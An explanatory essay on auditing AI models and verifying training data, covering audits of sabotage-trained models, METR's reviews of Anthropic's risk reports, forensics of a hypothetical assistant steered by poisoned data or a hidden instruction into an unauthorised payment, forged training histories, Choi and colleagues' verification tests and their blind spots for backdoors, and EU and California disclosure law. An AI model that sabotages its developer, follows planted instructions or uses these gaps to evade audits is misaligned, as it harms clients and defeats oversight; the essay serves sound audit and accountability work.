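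Auditors do better when a model doesn't conceal its behaviour. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. None of the three had been trained to conceal its behaviour.

### What METR could not establish

Commercial models have no deliberately planted secret, so auditors cannot check their conclusions against a known answer. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report, which gave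 Anthropic's own account of its evidence. The reviewers did not examine the training data or the models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even this modest extra access changed their conclusions.

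The training data might not have settled the matter either. Anthropic chose its own training data and has complete access to it, but in its report it treats the data as fairly weak evidence. The company concludes that severe, undetected misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and gives several separate arguments for this. From tests of the finished models, it infers that such misalignment is "unlikely". From the specific training processes it used, it infers only that unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The two claims are not exactly comparable, because the second also covers milder cases. Still, Anthropic puts more trust in tests of the finished models than in what it knows about their training.

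In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give some METR staff access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with much fuller access still face ambiguous evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what it showed overall. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take METR's conclusions partly on trust. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

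### Records of decision data

Auditors who investigate an incident also need the decision data. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised payment. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the firm's files, a hidden instruction in a message, or an update to the model.

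The company that trained the model can compare its weights with those of earlier versions and trace the assistant's behaviour to suspect training examples. The firm using the assistant can't inspect the model, but it has the prompts, the retrieved documents and a log of the assistant's actions, so it can replay the incident with a suspect document removed. A regulator with only inputs and outputs may have to build a substitute model and study that, which supports much weaker conclusions.

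Much of this evidence disappears quickly. The full text that a model receives when it acts may exist only for a moment, and unless somebody logs it, auditors cannot recover it later. The company behind the model may also update it without notice, so a regulator who repeats the original prompt a month later could be testing a different model.

### Checking that disclosed data are the real data

A developer who must disclose training data might disclose the wrong data. An auditor could train on the disclosed data and check whether the same weights come out, but this is expensive and unreliable. Small differences in rounding make repeated runs diverge, as Chang and colleagues found, so an honest developer can fail the check. Different data can also produce the same weights, so passing doesn't prove that the developer disclosed the right data.

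The earlier one-weight model predicts the same number for every input, and each update moves the weight towards the average of the batch. A batch of 1 and 7 has the same average, 4, as a batch of 3 and 5. A developer who trained on the first batch could therefore disclose the second, and anyone who repeated the calculation would get exactly the same weight.

In 2022 Anvith Thudi and others showed that something similar is possible with neural networks. They were studying whether a company could prove that it had deleted a person's data from a model. For each batch that contained the person's record, they looked for one without it that had almost the same average gradient. Swapping in these batches produces a forged history in which the model reaches practically the same weights without training on the record. The match is approximate, but a checker has to tolerate small differences anyway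 because of rounding. No one can therefore prove from the weights alone which data a developer used.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer commit to the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints from the training run, as well as the weights. The developer gives this history to a trusted checker, which tests whether it is genuine.

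The first test repeats short stretches of training between checkpoints, which leaves rounding differences little time to grow:

error = distance between repeated and reported weights ÷ average distance moved during the stretch

If the weights moved about 10 units during a stretch of training and the repeat ends 0.4 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is about 4%. The checker rejects stretches with an error above a set tolerance. Repeating every stretch would take as much computation as the original training, so the checker can repeat only a few.

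Another test, which takes less computation, relies on a finding by Choi and colleagues that a language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage fades as training continues. An auditor takes a sample of the text that the developer claims to have used between two checkpoints and measures how well each checkpoint predicts it, compared with text kept out of training. If the advantage doesn't jump at the second checkpoint, the model probably did not train on that text between the two checkpoints.

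Under either test, a developer can still compose a false dataset to fit the weights, as Thudi and others did. The scheme prevents this by deriving the random seed from the data. A hash function turns the whole dataset into a number that changes unpredictably if anyone alters a single character. That number, combined with a small random one that the developer picks, fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer swaps in a false record, the order changes and the checkpoints no longer show the expected pattern of memorization. This would also restrict Goldwasser and colleagues' dishonest contractor, who tampered with the random numbers.

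In trials on GPT-2, with 124 million weights, the new tests added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any stretches of training that were repeated as a check. They exposed histories assembled from two different runs, invented checkpoints, and claims to have used data that the developer had skipped. Secret extra data were harder to detect, because a checker can't test the model's memory of text the developer hasn't disclosed. Adding 5% of computer code to one stretch made the weights move suspiciously far, and repeating the stretch confirmed the fraud, but a modest addition to a few stretches would escape notice.

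Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect planted backdoors or copyright violations. It would probably miss Souly and colleagues' 250 planted documents, and it can miss small direct edits to the weights. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the seed has to be derived from the training data beforehand, and reinforcement learning generates data during training. For a leading language model, the method could at best verify the stages before reinforcement learning.

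### What the law requires

Legislators have asked for different things, and few of them amount to control. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | Who benefits | Sight of data | Power over data | Account of the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, data governance | Authorities | Full datasets | Some, through quality standards | No |
| EU AI Act, public summary | Everyone | Summary | No | No |
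| California's AB 2013 | Everyone | Summary | No | No |
| EU court judgment C-203/22 | The person affected | No | No | Yes |

Article 10 of the AI Act sets data governance duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The bank would have to document where its loan records came from and how it prepared them, look for gaps and biases, and make sure the records were relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Legislators have some power over the data because they set this standard, but the bank still picks the records. Under Article 74, the authorities can demand full access to the datasets. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge compliance, and only after checks based on data and documentation have proved insufficient.

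These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

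If Cen and Alur are right about strict dataset rules, the bank could satisfy Article 10 and still end up with an unfair model. The Act also sets requirements for accuracy and robustness in a separate article. New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur examine in detail, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The audit need not involve the training data or procedure, but it normally uses records of past candidates, so it may reveal little about applicants unlike them.

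Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the training content. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets, the kinds of data, and the web domains that supplied the most text. A newspaper could learn from the summary that a developer had copied its site, but not which articles the model had trained on, and nobody could use it to look for 250 planted documents.

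California's AB 2013 has required something similar since 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI available to the public in California must post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Customers can therefore find out whether a model learned partly from another model's output. The law also covers companies that substantially change a model by fine-tuning it. Like the European summary, the California summary describes the data but gives readers no control over them.

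A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. She wanted to know how the assessment worked. In its judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice held that EU data protection law entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. If the company that made the assessment considers the information a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

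The applicant is entitled to know how the bank used her income and debts. The bank's 200,000 training records don't contain that information, so handing them over would not meet this requirement. The bank could explain its procedure in a few sentences if its model had only two weights and a constant, but nobody can yet fully explain the procedure a large language model follows. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, but such a counterfactual explanation can be true of two banks with different procedures.
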